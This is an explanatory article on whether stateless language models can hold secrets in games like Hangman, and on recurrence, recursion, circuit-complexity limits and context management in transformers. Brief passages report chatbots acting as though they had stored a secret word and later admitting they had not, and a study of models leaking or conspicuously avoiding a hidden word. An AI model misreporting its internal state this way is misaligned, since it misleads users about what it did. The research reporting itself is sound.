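- A public-only agent is one whose reply probabilities depend only on the visible conversation, including the newest message.
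- A private-state task is one in which the agent secretly chooses an item s, and a fixed rule then determines each correct reply from s and the conversation.
- An agent has hidden-state consistency if all its replies are correct for some fixed s.
- An agent has public underdetermination if, until the rules of the game settle the secret, at least one other item also fits the conversation.

They prove that no public-only agent can guarantee both of the last two properties. In the proof, "apple" and "apply" both fit the conversation so far, and the player asks about the letter E. If the secret is "apple", the host must fill in the last blank. If it is "apply", the host must say that there is no E. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only host has the same reply probabilities in both and can't guarantee the correct reply in each.

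A host who picks "apple" in every game is a counterexample to the theorem. After the player guesses P, the host shows a blank, two Ps and two more blanks. "Apply" and "upper" also fit, so the conversation doesn't settle the word, yet all the host's replies are correct for one fixed word. The host needs only the conversation and the rule "the word is apple", so it is a public-only agent with both properties.

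The proof goes wrong in the case where the secret is "apply". Hidden-state consistency requires only that the replies fit some fixed word, and this host's word is never "apply". Baldelli and colleagues have proved only that one public-only policy can't give the correct replies for two different secrets after the same conversation. This is close to Shkolnikov's point about the runs that all ended in "DONE". The theorem would hold if the definitions also required that the secret could differ between two games with identical conversations. That requirement is reasonable, since a player who had met the "apple" host once would win every later game. But it requires the secret to be unpredictable, which is different from requiring the host to remember it.

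A less predictable host can also do without storage. Suppose the host counts the letters in the player's opening message and picks the word at that position in a fixed list. "Let's play Hangman!" has 15 letters and "Shall we play Hangman?" has 18, so they lead to different words. The host can forget the word after every turn and recount on the next. A language model with deterministic decoding likewise computes a fixed function of its input text. Its weights could in principle contain a more complicated rule of this kind that no player would guess, and every copy of the conversation would then have the same secret.

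Random sampling could even make the secret differ between games with the same opening. If the rule also depends on the number of letters in the host's first reply, and the software chooses the wording of that reply at random, each wording can lead to a different word. The first reply then works as a coded record of the secret. Shanahan and colleagues mention two easy remedies, a coded record in the visible conversation and a monologue that the user can't see.

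### Games with and without private notes

A stateless model could therefore host Hangman correctly, but experiments suggest that models seldom do. Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models in Hangman and in a diagnosis game, where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and answers questions about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others they asked whether a different candidate was the secret. There were five candidates, all consistent with the conversation, and one was the secret the model had just revealed. To pass, the model had to say "yes" to that one and "no" to the other four, without having given the secret away earlier.

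The table shows the range of pass rates across four models (GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, Qwen3 32B and 235B), with 50 games for each combination. The figures for notes come from the version in which each update replaces the whole note.

| What the model could read besides the conversation | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Items from one of four memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
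| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes, updated by the program every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

A host that answered all five questions by tossing a coin would pass 3% of the time, and one that had a 20% chance of saying "yes" to each question would pass 8% of the time. The Hangman scores without notes are therefore close to what guessing would produce. GPT-OSS 120B's 26% in the diagnosis game is clearly higher, perhaps because the model tended to name sarcoidosis whenever the answers allowed it.

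The models also had favourite words, such as "python" for GPT-OSS 20B, "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B and "apple" for Qwen3 235B. A model that picked the same word every time would pass the test. But when GPT-OSS 120B had only the conversation, it most often failed at Hangman by saying "yes" to several words that couldn't all be the secret. Its preference for "planet" affected what it revealed but didn't determine its other answers. In the diagnosis game, it usually denied every candidate, as most models did in the number game.

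The four memory systems store and retrieve what the user and the model said. This helped very little in Hangman, because neither had said the secret word. One system, for example, had stored that the user wanted to guess the letter H. In the diagnosis game, one of the systems raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26% to 50%, so the claim that such systems perform no better than the conversation alone is too strong.

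A model can keep track of a secret by writing it in a private note. After a few turns, one model's note listed the secret word "planet", the letters guessed, the lives left and the current pattern. The program inserted this text into the next prompt without showing it to the user. Such notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as keeping all the earlier reasoning. They worked best when a separate call to the model rewrote them after every reply, so the model didn't have to decide whether to make a note.

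Not every model did well with notes. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the diagnosis games whatever notes it had, and without notes it often failed by naming the illness during the game. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) shows a subtler leak. It gives models a secret word and has them write something without revealing it. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens, and a guesser named the word in the first round. When told to actively hide the secret, most models wrote about something so unlike it that the avoidance was detectable. For example, when the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety miles an hour.

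Huang and colleagues call written reasoning and other external stores a "bypass" and compare them to using a calculator in an arithmetic test. The comparison is fair if the aim is to find out what a model can do without writing. The model reads a private note as text, and the note is hidden only from the user, so it isn't a hidden commitment in the sense used here. This makes no difference to the player, because a person who writes a number on a slip of paper and keeps it under the table is as firmly committed as one who memorises it.

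Notes matter most for choices that a model can't work out again. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compares runs that keep an agent's earlier reasoning with runs that drop it, on tasks where the agent has to track a changing situation. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn without its earlier reasoning and about 3,600 with it, which suggests that it was rederiving much of what it had lost. A model can work out where a file is when the command that moved it is still in the text, but it can't recover a word that it picked at random and never wrote down.

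### Secrets in reasoning traces

Reasoning models often write their secret in the reasoning trace, so their success depends on whether the trace is still available on the next turn. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3 in Google's chat interface, which displays a summary of the reasoning. On the first turn, the summary gave the secret word as "GALAXY". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered no. One would expect this if the first trace was no longer available and the model was choosing any six-letter word that fitted the conversation.

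They also tried GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three chatbots at first acted as if they had stored a word, then later agreed that they had not. That admission is weak evidence, because the user's message had asked them to admit it if they couldn't see the word in the conversation.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give two more examples, in which Gemini 3 has to think of a number from 1 to 100 and respond to guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The faster version of the model, which showed no reasoning, answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. No number is both below 41 and above 70. The earlier guesses and answers were all in the model's context window and ruled out "higher", so it could have avoided the contradiction without holding a secret number.

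In the other example, Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its trace and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. The user then guessed 42, and the model again answered "lower". Mozer and colleagues say that 42 was still part of the model's input, so they regard this as a failure to use information it had. If so, it resembles GPT-4o's contradictions when the target was in its input. But if the interface had dropped the trace, the model had only the earlier exchange showing that the number was below 60, and "lower" was consistent with that. The visible conversation doesn't show which explanation is right, and each calls for a different fix.

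Mozer and colleagues add that this test dates from about 2020 and that developers may have trained other models to pass it. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their reasoning traces between turns. In Baldelli and colleagues' Hangman tests, systems that retained their reasoning scored 82% to 98%, which suggests that these newer models should usually be able to host the game if they write the word in their trace on the first turn. Shkolnikov tested more recent models than the other studies did, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, but he made them reply only "DONE", so they had no written choice to read later. A fair retest of today's leading models would have to record whether they wrote a secret in the trace and whether the service sent that trace back to them on later turns.

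## Recurrence, recursion and feeding a model its own output

A model that writes its secret word in a reasoning trace and reads it on the next turn takes its own output as input. The decoding loop does the same with every token. People often call this recurrence or recursion, but both words have narrower meanings in computing. A recurrent system updates an internal state, and a recursive one can set a task aside and come back to it. Both have different limits from a system that rereads its own text.

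### Four kinds of repetition

Iteration is the broadest of these terms. A program repeats a step F, starting each time from the previous result:

x ← F(x)

The decoding loop is an iteration, because each step takes a text and returns one that is a token longer. It is also autoregressive. In autoregression, a term from statistics, a rule g computes each output o from the k outputs before it:

o(t) = g(o(t−1), o(t−2), …, o(t−k))

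Recurrence means computing each new internal state h from the previous internal state and the new input x:

h(t) = g(h(t−1), x(t))

The push-button light works this way. Its next state depends only on its present state and the next press, and it can continue without a written record.

In recursion, a procedure solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller part of it, and then resumes the work it had suspended. A program could count the coins in a box that may contain smaller boxes like this:

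```
count(box):
    total = number of loose coins in box
    for each smaller box inside it:
        total = total + count(smaller box)
    return total
```

While the program counts an inner box, the unfinished total for the outer box has to wait somewhere.

*Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent* (Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) uses the Fibonacci numbers to distinguish autoregression from recurrence. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), so the last two numbers are enough to compute the next one.

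Now suppose that each step outputs only whether the number is greater than 1,000. After 377 and 610, the last two outputs are "no" and "no", and the next should be "no". After 610 and 987, they are again "no" and "no", but the next should be "yes". The last two outputs are therefore not enough to continue the sequence.

Someone with the complete list of outputs could still get the right answer. Sixteen outputs of "no" mean that the next number is the seventeenth, and a formula gives any Fibonacci number from its place n in the sequence:

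F(n) = (φⁿ − (1 − φ)ⁿ) / √5, where φ ≈ 1.618

The outputs keep all the information that matters here, but the person must start the calculation again or know a shortcut. Similarly, a language model's token records only part of the vector that produced it. The model can recompute the vector from the text, but it can't continue from the token as if it still had the vector.

Zhang and colleagues write the autoregressive model's new state as a function of earlier tokens alone. This formula leaves out the intermediate results from earlier positions, which attention reads from the key-value cache. Through this cache, a transformer's earlier internal states can affect later ones, but information never passes through it from the last layers back to the first.

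### Why an updated state climbs through the layers

If layer 5 computes a result at one token, later tokens can use it from layer 6 upwards, but not in their first five layers. Mozer and colleagues explain that a model therefore runs out of layers after updating a state enough times. Each update combines the state's old value with the new input, so the new value appears at least one layer above the old one.

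Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups and somebody makes four swaps. The table shows the earliest layer that could contain the ball's new position, if we generously assume that one layer is enough for one update.

| Swap | Ball's new position | Earliest layer if nothing is written | Earliest layer if each position is written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cups 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
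| Cups 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cups 2 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If a model with 32 layers works this way and has to answer immediately, it can follow at most 32 swaps. If it writes "2", "3", "1" and "1" as it goes, each position becomes a token and enters the next forward pass at the first layer. That pass needs only the last position written and the next swap. The model can then follow many more swaps without extra layers, but it needs a full forward pass for each one.

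Mozer and colleagues also apply this account to the meaning of words. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model gave advice for a river bank, but when asked next whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues cite work by Lepori and others on a smaller Google model, Gemma 2 9B, in which the early layers represented a mixture of the two meanings of "bank" and only deeper layers represented the river meaning clearly. The early layers at later tokens have no access to the deeper layers' result, so they may start from the more common association with money.

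This explanation is plausible, but the measurements come from a different model than the one in the conversation. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this mistake much less often.

### Shortcuts that avoid updating step by step

A model doesn't have to follow the cups one swap at a time. For some problems, it can get the final state from a single operation on the whole input. For example, it can tell whether the push-button light is on by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd.

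Tracking the ball under the cups takes more work because the order of the swaps matters. But any series of swaps has the same effect as a single rearrangement, so a model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs. In the example, the first two swaps together move whatever is at position 1 to position 3, and the last two move whatever is at position 3 to position 1, so the ball ends where it started.

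A model can combine all the pairs in a round at the same time, so four swaps take two rounds and 1,024 swaps take ten. This works because the intermediate results stay small however long the series of swaps is. Three cups have only six possible rearrangements, and five have 120.

The same method works in principle for any system with a fixed, finite number of states. A chessboard has a finite number of positions, so the effects of moves can also be combined in pairs, in parallel. Zhang and colleagues are wrong to say that following a chess game requires one sequential step per move. A fully general program would be hard to build in practice, because it would have to represent what a series of moves does to every possible board.

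### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

Theorists ask whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers can always find a shortcut that works for inputs of any length. They study this by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits have threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. In the class NC¹, which contains TC⁰, each gate has at most two inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

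William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without generating intermediate tokens. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) applies this result to state tracking. Tracking the order of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as most complexity theorists believe, no such transformer can do this correctly for every sequence, however long.

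The difficulty of tracking objects depends on how many there are. Circuits in TC⁰ can follow three or four cups through any number of swaps, so the three-cup example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that it is hard. The input format can matter too. The hardness result for chess applies when each move gives only the starting and ending squares. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the board easier to follow.

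The theorem assumes that the model's arithmetic uses a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. If the number of bits is fixed, the limit is stricter. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a transformer, answering at once, can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates. Circuit theorists have proved, without relying on a conjecture, that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether an arbitrarily long string has an odd number of 1s. The transformer therefore can't solve even the push-button light problem for inputs of unlimited length.

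Yet in Li and colleagues' experiments, a one-layer transformer learned the same odd-or-even task at the lengths they tested. A limit that applies as inputs grow without bound is weak evidence of what a particular model can do with a few hundred tokens.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate how many layers are enough for inputs of a given length. They construct a looped transformer, which repeats the same block of layers a number of times that grows as the logarithm of the input length. It can reproduce the yes-or-no answers of any finite automaton, including one that tracks five cups.

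An ordinary transformer with 32 layers could do this for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and one with 80 layers for up to 440,000. In this construction, every four extra layers double the input length the model can handle. Widening the layers instead is a poor substitute because, under the standard conjectures, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

Training may not find the weights that a construction shows to exist. But when Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on hard problems of this type, the number of layers needed to solve them also grew roughly with the logarithm of the input length.

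Mozer and colleagues object that looping the layers doesn't give a model indefinite memory for a changing state. The two papers are compatible. Looping gives a model more layers to use, but information still moves through them in one direction, so longer inputs need more loops. The logarithmic saving also depends on combining updates compactly, which isn't possible for every update rule.

### What written steps add

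Each token a transformer writes allows another pass through all its layers, with that token available as input to the first layer. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. Roughly, the model can compute one gate at a time and write down the gate's output, 0 or 1, for later steps to read.

In this theorem, the number of layers and the bits in each value are fixed, but the length of the internal vectors can grow with the logarithm of the input length, and the weights can differ for each input length. The model can follow five cups if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically, the model can't solve any problem outside AC⁰, so a few words of reasoning don't remove the limit.

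Li and colleagues also trained transformers on several tasks, including composing rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly and computing a circuit's output. Models with few layers succeeded when they wrote out their steps, but otherwise the models needed many layers or failed altogether.

According to Merrill and Sabharwal, handling longer inputs to a finite automaton requires the number of layers to grow only as fast as the logarithm of the input length, while the number of written steps has to grow faster than that. Following 1,000 swaps takes about ten rounds of pairing, compared with 1,000 written positions if the model records every swap. Written steps have a practical advantage, though, because a developer can allow more of them without changing the model.

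These theorems assume that the model carries out every step correctly. A model that makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 steps, and never corrects its mistakes, completes 1,000 steps correctly only about 37% of the time. A finite context window also limits how many earlier steps the model can read.

### Recurrent models with the same limit

State-space models are an alternative to transformers that carry a fixed-size internal state from one token to the next. The best-known examples are S4 and Mamba. Their basic formula is a recurrence:

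h(i) = A(i) h(i−1) + B(i) x(i)

Here A and B are tables of numbers that determine how much of the old state to keep and how to add the new input. Merrill and colleagues prove that two such models, S4 and Mamba, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Assuming again that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, these models can't follow five cups over unlimited lengths either, even though they never have to move their state to a higher layer.

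This is because their update rules are very restricted. S4 uses the same A at every step. Mamba's A depends on the input, but it multiplies each number in the state by a separate factor and never mixes the numbers. Multiplying by 2 and then 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 3 and then 2, but the order of swaps matters. If the ball starts at position 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. In the opposite order, the swaps move it to position 2.

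Because the updates are so simple, a circuit can calculate their combined effect without following them one by one. Expanding the formula turns the final state into a sum of separate contributions from the inputs:

h(i) = Σ A(i) A(i−1) ⋯ A(j+1) B(j) x(j), summing over all j ≤ i

A circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute this sum for S4 and Mamba. The proof assumes that the number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that the step-by-step and expanded versions give the same result despite rounding. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion when the number of bits can grow as any polynomial in the length.

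Merrill and colleagues then trained several kinds of model on sequences of rearrangements of five objects, using the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. A traditional recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tested, as did a modified state-space model whose matrix A depended on the input and could mix the numbers in the state. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, although S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than the transformer.

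Those three models also needed extra layers for an easier set of 60 operations in which the order still mattered, even though a circuit with a fixed number of layers can handle that set. Either these models can't express the circuit's solution, or training didn't find it.

Despite the paper's title, S4 and Mamba do have state in one sense, because changing h between two tokens would change later outputs. But their update rules cannot combine that state with new input in enough different ways. Being recurrent is therefore not enough to make a model good at following a changing situation.

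### How much a token can carry

When a transformer writes down a step, the result has to fit into tokens. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most about 17.6 bits. An internal vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, as many as about 3,700 tokens can carry. Even a 768-number vector from the smallest GPT-2, stored the same way, takes up as many bits as about 700 tokens can carry.

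These figures compare storage sizes, not useful information. Many of the bits in a vector may be redundant or irrelevant to the task, and a token usually carries less information than its maximum because the surrounding text makes it partly predictable. When the software samples a token, some of the token's information comes from the random draw rather than the vector.

In a language model, tokens are not the only link between steps, because attention also passes results forward from every layer through the key-value cache. The comparison therefore doesn't show, as is sometimes argued, that a model loses nearly all its thinking after every token. Its higher layers can use earlier conclusions that were never written down. But only tokens can enter at the first layer, so the model has to put a conclusion into words to work on it again from there.

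How much this matters depends on the task. The position of a ball under three cups takes 1.6 bits, and a complete arrangement of five cups takes 6.9, so either could fit in one token. The hundredth Fibonacci number has 21 digits and would take several. A half-formed judgement about which of many explanations is most likely is harder to write down. A model may write only the leading explanation and have to work out the others again if it needs them.

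Mozer and colleagues consider written reasoning a poor solution for inferences that people make without effort, such as settling on the meaning of "bank". They discuss experimental models that feed an internal vector back to the first layer in place of a token. The vector can carry more information than a token, but using it makes training slower. An ordinary transformer can process every position of a training text at once because it already has all the tokens. If each position needs a vector from the previous position's last layer, the model has to process the positions in order.

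### Why rereading is not recursion

The decoding loop can look recursive because its output keeps returning as input. One could even write it as a procedure that calls itself:

```
decode(text):
    if text is complete, return text
    return decode(text + next token)
```

But this procedure has nothing left to do once the inner call returns, so the program doesn't need to store its place. Programmers call this tail recursion, which is equivalent to a simple loop. Recursion helps with hard problems when it breaks them into smaller ones, but here the text gets longer with each call.

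To work out 2 × (4 + (9 − 6)), a recursive program suspends the multiplication while it works out the outer bracket, and suspends the addition while it works out the inner one. It keeps the suspended tasks in a call stack, a list in which the most recently suspended task resumes first.

| Active task | Suspended tasks, most recent first | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × (4 + (9 − 6)) | None | Calls the outer bracket |
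| 4 + (9 − 6) | 2 × ? | Calls the inner bracket |
| 9 − 6 | 4 + ?, then 2 × ? | Returns 3 |
| 4 + 3 | 2 × ? | Returns 7 |
| 2 × 7 | None | Returns 14 |

A language model can imitate recursion in a single text by writing out the nested steps. It then has to infer from the text which tasks are still open, and the details of finished tasks stay in the context window. Alternatively, the surrounding program can keep the stack of open tasks.

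*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes a minimal version of this arrangement. When the model writes a request to solve a subproblem, the program suspends the current text and starts the same model on a new text that contains only the subproblem. That copy can make requests of its own. When the copy returns an answer, the program deletes the copy's working, adds the answer to the suspended text and lets the model continue from there.

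The suspended texts are part of the system's state because changing one would change what happens when the program resumes it. The model can't read them while they are suspended. The stack is outside both the weights and the decoding loop, so the recursion is a property of the system as a whole.

### What a call stack makes possible

Yang and colleagues compare what different arrangements can compute when the model can read only S tokens at a time, where S is at least the input length. The result for a single growing text comes from earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal. The last column covers the case where S can grow as any polynomial of the input length.

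| Arrangement | Problems it can solve | With a polynomial S |
|---|---|---|
| One growing text | All that take about S steps, and none that need much more than S² | Those solvable in polynomial time |
| Calls nested to a fixed depth | Those that need an amount of memory proportional to S | Those solvable with polynomial memory |
| Calls nested to any depth | Those that take a number of steps exponential in S | Those solvable in exponential time |

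A system that nests calls only to a fixed depth can do no more than one that keeps a single text and repeatedly summarises it. Unlimited nesting allows more because a deep stack can hold far more text than the model can read at once. Yang and colleagues also prove that a more elaborate controlling program can't extend the limit for unlimited nesting by more than a constant factor in S, as long as its tools aren't more powerful.

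The theorem assumes a simplified form of attention and unlimited storage for the stack. The number of nested calls may have to grow exponentially, so no real system could use the full power the theorem describes. Recursion also doesn't help a model find a fact in a long document it hasn't read, since the relevant passage must still enter some active text.

Yang and colleagues tested recursion on logic puzzles where the task is to decide whether a set of statements can be marked true or false so that every condition is met. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to mark one statement true or false, call itself on the simplified puzzle, and try the opposite value if that failed. It was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 70%, 55% and 49%. But the small model had trained on worked solutions to this kind of puzzle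 and GPT-4o was only prompted, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from recursion.

A second experiment is more informative because all three methods used the same small transformer and training examples. The models had to reproduce a search for a winning move in Go on a 4×4 board. The first kept all its work in a single text, the second also used a single text but could replace finished work with a summary, and the third used recursive calls.

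| Method | Correct searches, familiar lengths | Correct searches, longer than in training | Most tokens in view at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single text | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| Single text with erasing | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

All three named the right winner at least 96% of the time at familiar lengths, often despite errors in the search. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the intended procedure.

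### Models that call other models from code

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses calls to a language model mainly to handle long inputs. The system stores the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only the prompt's length and beginning. The model writes code to examine parts of the prompt, and that code can call a language model on any part, thousands of times if necessary. The results stay in variables, and the main model sees only a short extract of what its code prints.

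The experiments varied how deeply the calls could nest. At level one, the main model can call ordinary language models, which can't make further calls, so the system becomes strictly recursive only at level two. The table gives scores out of 100 on two tests with long lists of entries. Answers depend on nearly every entry in the first test and on nearly every pair of entries in the second.

| Method | GPT-5, entries | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, entries | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
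|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt in the window | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Calls nested one level | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Calls nested two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Calls nested three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5's score on pairs rose from almost zero to 76, but more than half of that gain came from moving the prompt into a variable and letting the model write code, without calling other models. Deeper calls helped on pairs and made little difference on single entries. With Qwen3-Coder, nesting calls more than one level deep lowered both scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in its code, which spread when the models it calls also write faulty code. The pairs test had only 20 questions and the single-entry test had 50, so small differences in the table mean little.

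How a model divides up the work also matters. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% by itself and 50.6% with calls nested one level deep, but its score on the mathematical problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the prompt included advice on how to break the problems down, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematical score to 32.0%.

### When reading less helps

Recursive calls hide most of the history from the model at each step. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how this affects what a model learns. They prove that a transformer reading the complete text can reproduce anything the recursive version can learn to do, with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant-factor increase in weights.

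They then trained pairs of six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions built from operations such as adding, doubling and squaring, giving only the last digit of each result. Both models in a pair learned from the same calculations, but one read the full record of every call while the other read only its current subproblem. The longest record in training had about 595 tokens.

| Length of the record, compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Model reading everything |
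|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 99.6–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On calculations like those in training, the recursive model needed somewhat fewer examples than the model that read everything, but the latter caught up. On longer calculations, the model that read everything soon did no better than guessing one of ten digits at random.

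To find out why, Yang and colleagues planted misleading patterns in the training examples. In one version, a value returned by a deeply nested call always equalled the final answer, so a model could succeed by copying it. In a test where this pattern no longer held, the model that read everything gave the copied value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time. The recursive model, which couldn't see that value when it produced its answer, was right 87.3% of the time.

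These were small transformers trained on artificial expressions, and the training examples showed the right way to divide each problem. A general-purpose model has to find a suitable division itself, as GPT-5.2 had to with the mathematical problems. Isolation also protects the recursive model only from irrelevant text outside the current subproblem. Its accuracy fell to 76.4% on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were longer than any it had seen in training.

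## What happens when the history outgrows the window

Recursive calls keep each text short by giving the model only one subproblem at a time. Most chats and agents instead have a single history that keeps growing. Once it outgrows the context window, the surrounding program has to select which tokens the model reads next. This selection affects what a chatbot forgets, and in theory it also limits what the whole system can compute.

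### One system or a family of models

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe such a system as three parts, (T, D, C). T is the transformer, the function that earlier sections called f, with fixed weights and a window of N tokens. D is the decoding rule, which picks a token from T's probabilities. They treat D as deterministic, which can include sampling if the random numbers come from a fixed seed. C is the context manager. It stores a text r, which can be longer than the window, and the system repeats three operations:

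w(t) = C_w(r(t))

y(t) = D(T(w(t)))

r(t+1) = C_r(y(t), r(t))

The program that manages the chat selects the text for the context window. The model and the decoding rule then produce a token, which the program uses to update the stored text. While a chat is short, the window contains all of the stored text. Once the history outgrows the window, the system's state is the stored text plus anything else the program keeps, and the model sees only part of that state.

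Only r can grow in this description, which matters for the many papers that call transformers Turing-complete. A class of machines is Turing-complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, one machine in the class computes it on inputs of every length. Many of the proofs let the window expand to hold the input and every written step, or give the model's internal numbers more digits as the input grows, so they describe a different transformer for each input length.

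Cui and colleagues regard the proofs with growing windows as useful estimates of the resources a task needs, but not as results about a deployed model. Similarly, engineers can design a circuit to add numbers of any given length, but this doesn't give them one circuit that can add all numbers. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can't add two 9-bit numbers.

### Replacing old text with a summary

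Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex can replace the earlier part of a session with a summary. In Cui and colleagues' version, the context manager feeds text into the window until it is almost full, prompts the model for a summary, replaces the text with it, and then feeds in more text.

Suppose such a system reads a string of 0s and 1s, then a # sign, then a second string, and has to check whether the two strings are equal. When it reaches the # sign, it has just condensed the first string into a summary of 1,000 tokens, which can carry about 17,600 bits. If the string has 20,000 bits, there are more possible strings than possible summaries, so two different strings, a and b, must lead to the same summary. From then on, the system can't tell them apart. If it correctly labels a#a a match, it will also wrongly label b#a a match. A longer summary only raises the string length at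 which this must happen.

The general proof uses the same idea. A Turing machine can simulate the whole system by reading the input once from left to right. However long the input is, the machine needs only N cells for the window and a fixed number more for the transformer's arithmetic. It therefore has finitely many states, which makes it a finite automaton. So the system can recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can distinguish from all others. The strings with an odd number of 1s form a regular language, but pairs of equal strings, palindromes and correct binary additions don't.

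This does not contradict the earlier result that repeated summarising gives a system memory proportional to the number of tokens it can read at a time. That result assumed a window at least as long as the input, whereas here the window stays the same size while the input grows.

### Treating the text as a queue

Another context manager treats the stored text as a queue. The model reads the first N tokens and generates one more. The context manager adds that token to the end of the stored text and deletes the first token, which moves the window forward by one. In ordinary decoding, the new token instead goes directly after the text in the window.

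*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows that a window of two tokens is enough for this method. Suppose the text is A B C* D, and the mark has to move left from C to B. The rules treat B and B* as different tokens. An unmarked token gets the mark if the next token has it, a marked token loses it, and all other tokens stay the same.

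| Text | Tokens in the window | Token added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A B C* D | A B | A |
| B C* D A | B C* | B* |
| C* D A B* | C* D | C |
| D A B* C | | |

After three steps, the mark is on B and the tokens are still in the same circular order. The mark can do the job of Turing's worker, recording a place on the tape and a state. Moving it right is harder because each token can respond only to the one after it, so Schuurmans and colleagues send a series of signals round the circle. In a text of 100 tokens, moving the mark left takes 99 steps and moving it right takes 980,201.

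Each step removes one token and adds one, so the text never becomes longer than the input. A Turing machine can simulate this system with tape proportional to the input length, and the system can simulate any Turing machine that needs only that much tape. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer can follow any table of rules for two-token windows. The system can compare two strings of any length by marking the first symbol of each, checking that they match, moving both marks to the next symbol and repeating.

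If the model can sometimes add two tokens in one step, the text can grow without limit and the system becomes Turing-complete. Logicians have known this kind of queue as a Lag system since 1963. Schuurmans and colleagues constructed one with 2,027 rules that can imitate any Turing machine, and found a prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly at temperature zero. One test per rule was enough because the model is stateless and, however long the computation, receives only the same instructions followed by one of 2,027 pairs of symbols.

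### How long the window has to be

The queue also helps to answer how large a window a problem needs if the window is allowed to grow. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, consider transformers with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision. They prove that

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that such a transformer can solve on inputs of length n with a window proportional to s(n), where s(n) is at least n. The right side is the set that a Turing machine can solve with tape proportional to s(n).

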